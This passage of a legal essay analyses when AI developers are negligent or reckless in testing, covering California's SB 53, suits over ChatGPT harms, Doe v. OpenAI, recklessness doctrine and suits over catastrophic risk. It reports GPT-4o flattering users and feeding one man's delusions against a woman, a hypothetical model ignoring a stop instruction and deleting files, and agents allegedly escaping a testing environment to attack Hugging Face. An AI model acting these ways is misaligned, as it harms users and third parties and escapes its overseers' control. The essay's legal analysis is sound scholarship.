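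California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most powerful models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to a list of subjects, such as the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or the length of testing. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

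SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because it requires developers to "comply with" their own policies, so a developer that promises a test and skips it has broken the law. But the law requires less of developers that promise less, and those may be the developers that most need strict requirements. METR compared the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025 and found that their commitments differed. Nine had set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine said when they would run evaluations. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that the results would not understate the danger.

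New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before using or releasing it, to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

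Of the laws in force, only the EU's clearly requires a developer to investigate. None lets an injured person claim damages for a developer's failure to test, and all focus on very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk that a chatbot will harm vulnerable users one at a time would not qualify, however many users it harmed.

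The lawsuits about ChatGPT reflect this gap. A plaintiff can sometimes prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute, which lawyers call negligence per se. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, summarises a motion describing eight of the suits. Four of the eight argue negligence per se, but they rely on California's old prohibition on encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability for the claim that OpenAI did too little testing.

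### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the main model behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The plaintiffs in *Raine* and several later suits allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* gives more detail from complaints filed in November 2025. Those plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would unveil a rival model on 14 May and ordered a launch the day before. They also allege that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed", and that several senior safety researchers resigned in protest. By contrast, OpenAI had spent months evaluating GPT-4, its previous major model.

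OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough, and no court has decided who is right. In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered twelve suits to proceed together (The National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" and not a product. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their product liability claims, and what counted as reasonable testing would matter even more. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October.

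The alleged reason for the deadline is more damaging than the length of the testing, because a large team with good automated tests might learn more in a week than a small one in three months. If OpenAI stopped testing because of Google's schedule, its reason was not a judgement by its staff that further tests would reveal little.

The plaintiffs also have to show what a longer investigation would have found. This may be difficult because much of a developer's most formal testing is designed to find other dangers. According to METR, OpenAI's preparedness policy in late 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Two more months of such tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would answer a suicidal teenager after hundreds of messages. Under the reasoning in *Valentine*, the plaintiffs would have trouble linking the shortened tests to a death.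 Their better argument is that the test plan should have included long emotional conversations, because any expert would have expected lonely and distressed people to use a friendly chatbot in this way. If so, the developer could have been careless even if it had completed its plan.

Timing matters too. The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died in July 2025, sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to IBTimes UK, she alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times from January 2024 onwards, and that the company's safety systems never intervened. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The first of those conversations took place before GPT-4o existed, and Alice died almost fourteen months after its launch. During those months OpenAI changed the model and learned a good deal about it.

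In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that some expert testers had told it before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

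The testers' remark was a borderline warning sign. "Slightly off" hardly identifies a danger, but somebody could easily have asked the testers what they meant. By the end of April the warning was specific and public. If OpenAI then failed to check whether the same tendency was harming vulnerable users, the plaintiffs have a stronger case about the months that followed than about the week of testing in May 2024. They could point to records of real conversations that OpenAI had and could have examined, rather than guess what a test might have shown.

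### *Doe v. OpenAI*

A San Francisco woman's lawsuit, filed in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe, raises the question of what a company must do when a warning concerns a single user. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea, and that GPT-4o encouraged the belief and told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also alleges that GPT-4o wrote him dozens of reports, in the style of psychological assessments, that presented Doe as dishonest and abusive, and that he sent these to her family, friends and colleagues.

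On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity its automated system had classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company replied later that day that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. The next day it told him the deactivation had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access. According to the complaint, a member of the safety team decided to restore it. Over the following days he sent OpenAI a link to one of the reports about Doe. He also told its staff that his access was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too quickly to read them. The complaint alleges that they treated this as a login problem.

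Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She named the man, called him her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT against her and asked the company to ban him. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying it was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man then left threatening voicemails, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included making bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

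These are allegations, and some rest on incomplete evidence. Doe's lawyers had not seen the man's conversations with ChatGPT when they wrote the complaint, so they relied on what he had sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. The complaint says that the account OpenAI reviewed in August contained conversations called "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the titles come from a screenshot he sent her about four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so they don't show what a reviewer could have seen in August. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh suggests a fairly innocent explanation for the second title, which he thinks probably refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea deprive their unborn children of oxygen.

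The automated flag is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. If one user in 100,000 were planning a mass attack (the numbers here are invented), a system that caught all of them but also flagged one innocent user in 1,000 would flag about 100 innocent people for every real attacker. A company that has a person review an account before restoring it has done at least some investigation. OpenAI would have to explain why two reviews reached opposite conclusions within a day, and whether the second reviewer read more or less than the first. The flag also concerned a different danger from the one that materialised. A reviewer could have been right to conclude that the man wasn't building a weapon and still have overlooked his fixation on Doe, but if the conversations named her as a target, as the complaint alleges, a careful reader should have noticed.

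Doe's letter in November is a much clearer trigger. It came from the person in danger, named the user, described what he was doing and offered further documents. OpenAI had the conversations and the record of the earlier flag, so staff could probably have checked her claims in a few hours. By then the company had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. If nobody looked, it is hard to think of a good reason. However, Doe can't yet know whether anyone did. Her complaint says that OpenAI "did nothing", while Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) says more cautiously that the company took no action she could see. OpenAI may have reviewed the user's account and decided to leave it alone, in which case the dispute would be about that decision.

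Her claim also depends on whom the duty protects, because she was not OpenAI's customer. American courts generally don't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did so. California's highest court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI rejects the comparison. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it told a federal court in November 2026 that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It has a point, since a therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to judge them.

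Doe's lawyers instead rely on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which a police officer made a driver stop in the central strip of a motorway and a truck then ran into the car. The court held that ordinary care includes not placing people where someone else's foreseeable conduct is likely to injure them. On this argument, OpenAI provided the means of harassing Doe and, having taken them away, gave them back, which goes beyond failing to rescue her. The complaint also alleges negligent entrustment, the rule under which someone who lends a car to a known drunk can be liable for the crash. Both arguments seem to fit the restored account better than the product as a whole, and once Doe had written, OpenAI could no longer say that it didn't know whom the man might hurt.

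In the suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well. The same defence would be far less persuasive in Doe's case, because a named victim had told the company about a named user.

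Even so, Doe could lose her lawsuit. Robert Tauler, an outside lawyer, called the causal link "very attenuated" in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*. The man didn't need a chatbot to leave a voicemail, and he could have used another company's chatbot to write the reports. Much of Doe's injury is emotional, which makes damages harder to win. If OpenAI had investigated in November and closed the account, it might have spared her some further reports and one coded death threat that he allegedly prepared with ChatGPT, but perhaps not the rest of the harm.

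OpenAI told the Daily Journal that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give his conversations to Doe's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). To grant a temporary order like this, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, but doesn't decide whether the defendant was negligent. OpenAI objected that barring someone from the whole service could violate his right to free speech. Volokh shares that concern about a court order, but points out that OpenAI could cut off a user by its own choice without raising the same constitutional problem.

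### How much investigation is enough

Tests can reveal a danger, but they can't prove that there is none. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 simulated conversations with a model, and it never encourages the simulated user to harm himself. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves reasonably plausible, which is roughly

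p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If real users have a million such conversations, the clean result is compatible with about 3,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests, all of which would have to resemble real use. So nobody can reasonably require a developer to test until it is certain, and the law of negligence has never required this.

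Scientific standards cannot yet settle when a warning sign requires a closer look. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most standards for managing AI risk date from a time when systems did one narrow job, and that there is no stable consensus on how to assess general-purpose ones. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that plaintiffs will find negligence harder to prove while the norms for testing, release, monitoring and safeguards are still emerging. A jury may also have to judge a company's decision years later, when the methods it should have used have become obvious.

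But disagreement among experts doesn't excuse everything. Ziosi and colleagues make a distinction that is useful for a court, between problems on which experts lack a consensus and those where experts agree on what to do but developers haven't done it. If specialists disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive its supervisors, a developer that chose a respectable method has probably taken enough care. A developer that failed to read a complaint, or tested an early version of a model and then released a more capable one, can't use this excuse, because nobody disputes that developers should read complaints and test the version they release.

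Since no amount of testing guarantees safety, a court has to judge how the developer searched for risks as well as what it found. The court can ask whether the developer looked for the dangers an expert would have expected, used methods available at the time, and followed up on its findings. It should also ask why the developer stopped. The company in the worked example could defend stopping after one clean study, but a competitor's announced launch date would not justify stopping unless the company had also concluded that further tests were not worth doing.

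When a developer would learn little from further testing, it can sometimes learn more by releasing the model to a small group and watching closely. Suppose the company in the worked example first gives its model to 2% of its customers, and the harm would be proportional to the number of users. The expected harm during the trial would be 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, a tenth of the cost of the further study. This is a sensible way to look for a fault that harms users one at a time, as long as the developer monitors the trial and can withdraw the model. The people in the trial still bear a risk, and the developer ought to tell them about it. The method is no use for a fault that could do all its damage at once, such as one that helps a single customer make a biological weapon, or for a model whose weights anyone can download on the first day.

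## Recklessness: going ahead despite a known risk

The company in the worked example was negligent in skipping the $20 million study, even if its managers never understood what the two warning signs meant. If they did understand and released the model anyway, they may have been reckless, and the company could face punitive damages or even criminal charges.

### The elements of recklessness

To prove recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk, and that doing so was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation.

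If a manager read his staff's 10% estimate and believed it, he was aware of the risk, even if he expected the release to go well. He is harder to judge if he thought his staff were exaggerating and honestly put the chance at 1%. At that figure the study wasn't worth its cost, so by his own estimate he did nothing unreasonable. Lawyers disagree about whether a defendant must realise that the risk is substantial, or need only be aware of some risk that is in fact substantial. Alexander and Ferzan, who think people are culpable only for risks they knowingly impose, would judge the manager by his own estimate. The drawback of this approach is that overconfident people escape blame more easily than realistic ones.

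Courts are less lenient towards people who saw a risk and took some care to reduce it, but knew they had not removed it. In the 1986 English case *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen*, a martial arts enthusiast aimed a kick near a shop window to show his friends how well he could control it, and broke the glass. He said he had thought the window was safe, but he also said he had eliminated as much risk as possible. The court held that he was reckless, because he knew some risk remained and took it to show off. A developer that installs safeguards and knows they sometimes fail is also knowingly taking a risk, though it may have a much better reason.

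The reason for taking a risk matters because even a grave risk can be justifiable. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill a patient who has no safer chance of survival. In the worked example, the company has to justify the $80 million of expected harm that the study would have removed, and its only reason for leaving that harm in place was to save $20 million. The company might say that its model will do the public $500 million of good, far more than the $100 million of expected harm, but it could have done the study first and kept most of that benefit.

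Because recklessness requires a gross deviation, the criminal law does not punish every bad trade-off. No formula defines a gross deviation, and jurors might reasonably disagree about a company that saved $20 million at an expected cost to others of $80 million. If the company could have got the same information by running an existing test overnight for $20,000, the deviation would very likely be gross. A developer's conduct might look less extreme if its rivals skip the same test, but following industry custom is not a complete defence to recklessness, just as it is not one to negligence.

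### Overlooking an obvious risk

English criminal law also requires awareness. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning. The fire spread to the bins and then the building, causing about £1 million of damage. The boys said they had expected the fire to burn itself out. Since *R v Caldwell* in the early 1980s, English courts had treated defendants as reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious risk, and had applied this rule even to a tired 14-year-old girl of low intelligence who accidentally burned down a shed. The House of Lords abandoned the rule and quashed the boys' convictions. Lord Bingham held that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

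American civil law can be stricter. Under section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of civil injury law that many courts follow, a person is reckless if two conditions are met. He must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his situation. The precaution he failed to take must also be so small a burden, compared with the risk, that his failure shows indifference to the risk.

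Suppose an adult lights some newspapers beside the same bins, takes a phone call and wanders off. The jury believes that he never thought about the fire spreading. He isn't reckless under *R v G* or the *Model Penal Code*, although a prosecutor might still prove criminal negligence under the Code. He is reckless under section 2, however, because he knew he had left papers burning beside the bins, and he could have stamped them out.

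Something similar could happen at an AI company. A product manager reads on Monday that a model sometimes ignored an instruction to stop during a test, and on Tuesday that it deleted a customer's files. Busy with the launch, he treats these as unrelated bugs and never considers what they might mean together. In England he is not reckless. Under section 2 he may be, if the danger would have been obvious to another product manager and a quick test would have confirmed it. If the only available precaution were the $20 million study, the plaintiffs would have more trouble, since a quarter of the expected saving is not obviously a slight cost. If he had suspected the connection and avoided checking it, his fault would be willful ignorance.

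The stricter rule is easier to defend in a civil court, where a defendant cannot go to prison. The practical difference is also smaller than it seems, because a jury can disbelieve a defendant who says he overlooked an obvious danger, and is more likely to do so the more obvious the danger was.

### Punitive damages

A plaintiff who wants punitive damages usually has to prove something close to recklessness. In California, they must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the state's highest court explained that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. A defendant's knowledge of facts that would have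 alerted someone else to the danger is therefore not enough, although a jury can treat it as evidence that he saw the danger too.

The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a motorway and was hit from behind by another car. It caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. The plaintiffs showed that Ford's own crash tests had revealed that the fuel system was weak, and that the company could have corrected it at a small cost per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, which the appeals court upheld.

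Ford had test results for a specific car part, whereas the company in the worked example has only an estimated 10% chance of a fault. It would argue that this doesn't make the dangerous consequences "probable". The plaintiffs would answer that nobody may knowingly expose the public to a one in ten chance of a billion-dollar disaster to save $20 million. If the court agreed with the plaintiffs, the company could owe punitive damages as well as compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and that when the compensation is already large, an equal amount may be the most the Constitution allows. Even that lower limit could add $1 billion in the worked example.

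### Very small chances of enormous harm

A powerful AI system might also create a risk that is much less likely than the fault in the worked example and much worse. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is

1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10

US regulators have used values close to $10 million per life. At $10 million each, ten deaths come to $100 million, the same as the expected harm in the worked example. If a $20 million study had an 80% chance of finding this danger too, it would save eight lives on average, at $2.5 million each. By Hand's formula, a company that skipped the study would be equally negligent in both cases. Whether it would be equally reckless depends on what counts as a "substantial" risk.

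A risk can be substantial even when the harm is improbable. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a skier going too fast down a slope in Colorado hit and killed another man. The lower courts threw out the charge of reckless manslaughter because the skier's conduct was not more likely than not to kill anyone. The state's highest court reinstated the charge, reasoning that pulling the trigger of a revolver aimed at someone's head is a substantial risk even if only one of its six chambers is loaded, and that a low probability may be enough when the possible harm is great. A jury later convicted the skier only of criminally negligent homicide. The one-in-six risk in the revolver example is, however, much higher than 1 in 100,000. Under Texas law on punitive damages, courts must consider both the probability and the magnitude of the harm, yet the Texas Supreme Court has said that a remote possibility of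 injury is not an "extreme" risk.

Everyday driving seems to support the Texas court. Americans suffer a little over one road death for every 100 million miles they drive, so an 800-mile journey has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. Nobody thinks a careful driver who makes the journey is reckless. The developer could add that each of the million people in danger has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which is no worse than the risk of a long drive. However, people choose to drive and benefit from it. Also, if a million people each drove 800 miles, about ten people would die, but no single driver would have made a decision that could kill a million.

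The estimate itself is also likely to be wrong, and the errors matter more in one direction. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that its figure of 1 in 100,000 is right, but there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the model and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance of disaster is then

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/9,100

That is about 110 expected deaths instead of ten, and nearly all of them come from the possibility that the developer's analysis is mistaken. A very low estimate can therefore justify a release only if the developer has excellent evidence for the estimate, and a developer that has done little testing will not have such evidence.

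"Substantial" is best read as depending on both probability and severity. If only probability mattered, someone could knowingly risk any number of lives without being reckless, provided the chance of harm was small enough. Alexander and Ferzan would drop the requirement that the risk be substantial altogether, because they think a person who imposes even a tiny risk for a bad enough reason is culpable. Section 2 of the Restatement comes close to this in practice, since it compares the burden of the precaution with the magnitude of the risk. A criminal prosecutor would still struggle to persuade a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the defendant had in mind a danger so unlikely that most people would treat its probability as zero.

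### Knowing that AI is dangerous

Several leaders of AI companies have publicly given far higher figures for the danger of AI as a whole. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". If his company then released a model that caused a disaster, a plaintiff would argue that he had known about the risk.

In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a thief tore a gas meter from a wall, and the escaping gas partly asphyxiated a woman next door. The court held that a reckless person must have foreseen "the particular kind of harm" that he did. He needn't have foreseen the details, but a general belief that an industry is dangerous isn't enough. An oil executive can know that drilling kills people every year without knowing that a valve on one of his platforms is cracked. Foresight is harder to prove with AI agents, which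 carry out tasks by themselves and may do things that no one at the developer predicted. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people to help with crimes. He proposes recklessness as one basis for punishing the agents' users, but prefers corporate governance rules and strict liability offences for developers.

Still, someone who believes Amodei's figure can't entirely separate it from his own releases. If the whole 25% came from the next 500 releases by all developers, with the same independent risk each time, the chance of disaster from each one would be

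1 − 0.75^(1/500) ≈ 1/1,700

This is much higher than 1 in 100,000. Amodei could still believe that nearly all of the risk comes from future systems much more capable than today's, or from other people's models, and that his next release is almost perfectly safe. But he would need a reason to think so, and the obvious one would be that his company had tested the model and understood the results. A leader who believes AI may well be catastrophic, and releases a powerful model that nobody has examined, has no such reason. His general belief gives him strong grounds to investigate, but it would make him reckless only if he also realised what it implied about the model he was releasing.

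### The nonprofits' lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 relies heavily on statements like Amodei's. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the allegation as one of "knowingly" creating catastrophic risks. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the plaintiffs are describing something closer to recklessness than to knowledge, because knowing about a risk of harm is different from knowing that the harm is practically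 certain.

They don't accuse anyone of a crime, however. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
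- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or property. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they point to past incidents and possible future harm. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes one defence, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies did something unlawful.

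The Unfair Competition Law doesn't generally require proof of any state of mind, but public nuisance may. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the court required proof that the companies actually knew about the hazard. This helps explain why the plaintiffs repeatedly make claims about what the companies "know". The plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News, and California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

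The plaintiffs want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). As described there, the order would apply equally to thoroughly tested and untested models. A judge may well hesitate to impose such a broad ban when legislatures have chosen to regulate the industry much more lightly. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

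### Public statements as evidence

Some statements in the complaint are better evidence of knowledge than others. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would exist in the meantime. He said this years before ChatGPT, possibly half in jest, and it is almost no evidence of what he knew when OpenAI released any particular model. Elon Musk's 2023 warning of "civilization destruction" is similarly vague. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes possible harms from human-level AI in some detail and treats the arrival of such AI by 2030 as plausible.

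Anthropic's statement to investors is the most formal. Two days before the plaintiffs sued, the company filed an amended registration statement, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Companies have their lawyers review such warnings, so Anthropic can hardly call this a careless remark. But companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. The warning shows that Anthropic had considered this type of disaster, but not that anyone there expected a particular model to cause it.

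General statements like these suit the nonprofits' case better than they would a claim about one release, because both the leaders' warnings and the nonprofits' objections concern the whole project of building ever more capable systems. But the same generality makes it hard for the nonprofits to show that a specific act was unlawful.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a more specific accusation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, also for unfair competition and public nuisance. The case centres on the attack on Hugging Face in July. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from a testing environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Staff may have been reckless if they ignored signs they understood, but were at most negligent if they missed them, unless a court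 applies the Restatement's broader definition. Bonta also said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight", according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the problem extensively, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has tested the allegations.

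Most large companies have said much less about AI risk than these developers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents from the companies' websites, including an annual report from each company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked every result. The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

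They found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race ahead of competitors, although a panel of 272 experts had rated these among the most severe risks. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't publicly traded, so the results don't describe the whole industry.

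A risk's absence from a company's annual report is poor evidence that the company didn't know about it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without doing anything serious about it. An acknowledgement is better evidence of what the company knew, since a company that publishes a warning about misalignment can't easily claim that nobody there had heard of it. But a company can meet the study's definition of acknowledgement by recognising the risk in general, so a plaintiff would still have to link that risk to the model that did the harm.

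Other companies' statements may also matter. Under *R v G*, they are relevant only if the defendant noticed them. Under the Restatement, a plaintiff could use competitors' warnings to show that a danger was obvious to people in the defendant's position. A defendant could reply that only 15% of developers in the study acknowledged misalignment, but this reply is weak if the defendant's own researchers work on the problem.

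### The argument from competition

A company that admits it knew about a risk has to argue that the risk was justified. The usual way is to point to the benefits. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, believes that AI will bring people more prosperity, health and freedom, according to Athrappully. Benefits like these may justify the risk that remains after reasonable testing, but they don't explain why a company should skip the testing. Another argument is that a less careful rival would build the system anyway. It has four premises:

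1. If this company doesn't build the system, a rival will soon build one that is just as powerful.
2. The rival would take less care, so its system would be more dangerous.
3. If this company builds its system, the rival will do less harm than it otherwise would.
4. A company may expose people to a risk in order to spare them a greater one.

If all four are true, building the system makes people safer, so it is hard to call the risk unjustifiable.

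Some evidence suggests that rivals would go ahead. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The quotation comes from a lawsuit described by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, in which four subscribers to AI services claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. They allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. If those leaders were sincere, each company's actions depend partly on what the others do, so none of them can treat its rivals' plans as fixed.

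A developer also can't claim that antitrust law forces it to race, because even the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object only to an agreement to do so. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case is continuing and that a federal judge has refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it. OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop, at least for a time. After Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's work, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

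The claim that the rival would be less careful is suspicious because every developer can make it about the others, and they can't all be right. A company is a poor judge of its own carefulness, especially when its survival depends on the answer. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer examined five developers' safety policies from 2023 to 2025 in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they report that none of the policies stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. They also write that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had published no analysis showing that its work reduces risk overall. A company may be right about its effect on risk without publishing its calculations, but a jury would have little reason to believe it.

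Even a more careful company may add to the danger instead of reducing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 3% chance. If the rival gives up, the total falls from 3% to 1%. If both companies go ahead, and the risks are independent, it rises to

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

The careful company therefore makes people safer only if its system has at least about a one in three chance of making the rival give up. If the race also leads the rival to cut its testing, raising the rival's risk to 4%, the required chance is about one in two. The careful company might do better if it discovered safety methods that the rival adopted, or built defences against the rival's system. But it would have to show that this was likely, and releasing a powerful model often encourages competitors to invest more.

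Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is permissible to do something dangerous because someone worse would otherwise do it. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he learns that if he refuses, it will hire someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, because what George does himself matters to him in a way that what the other chemist does doesn't. Williams's argument is less persuasive for an AI company, because strangers bear the risk and may care more about their safety than about the company's integrity. But those strangers have not agreed to let the company decide which risk they should face.

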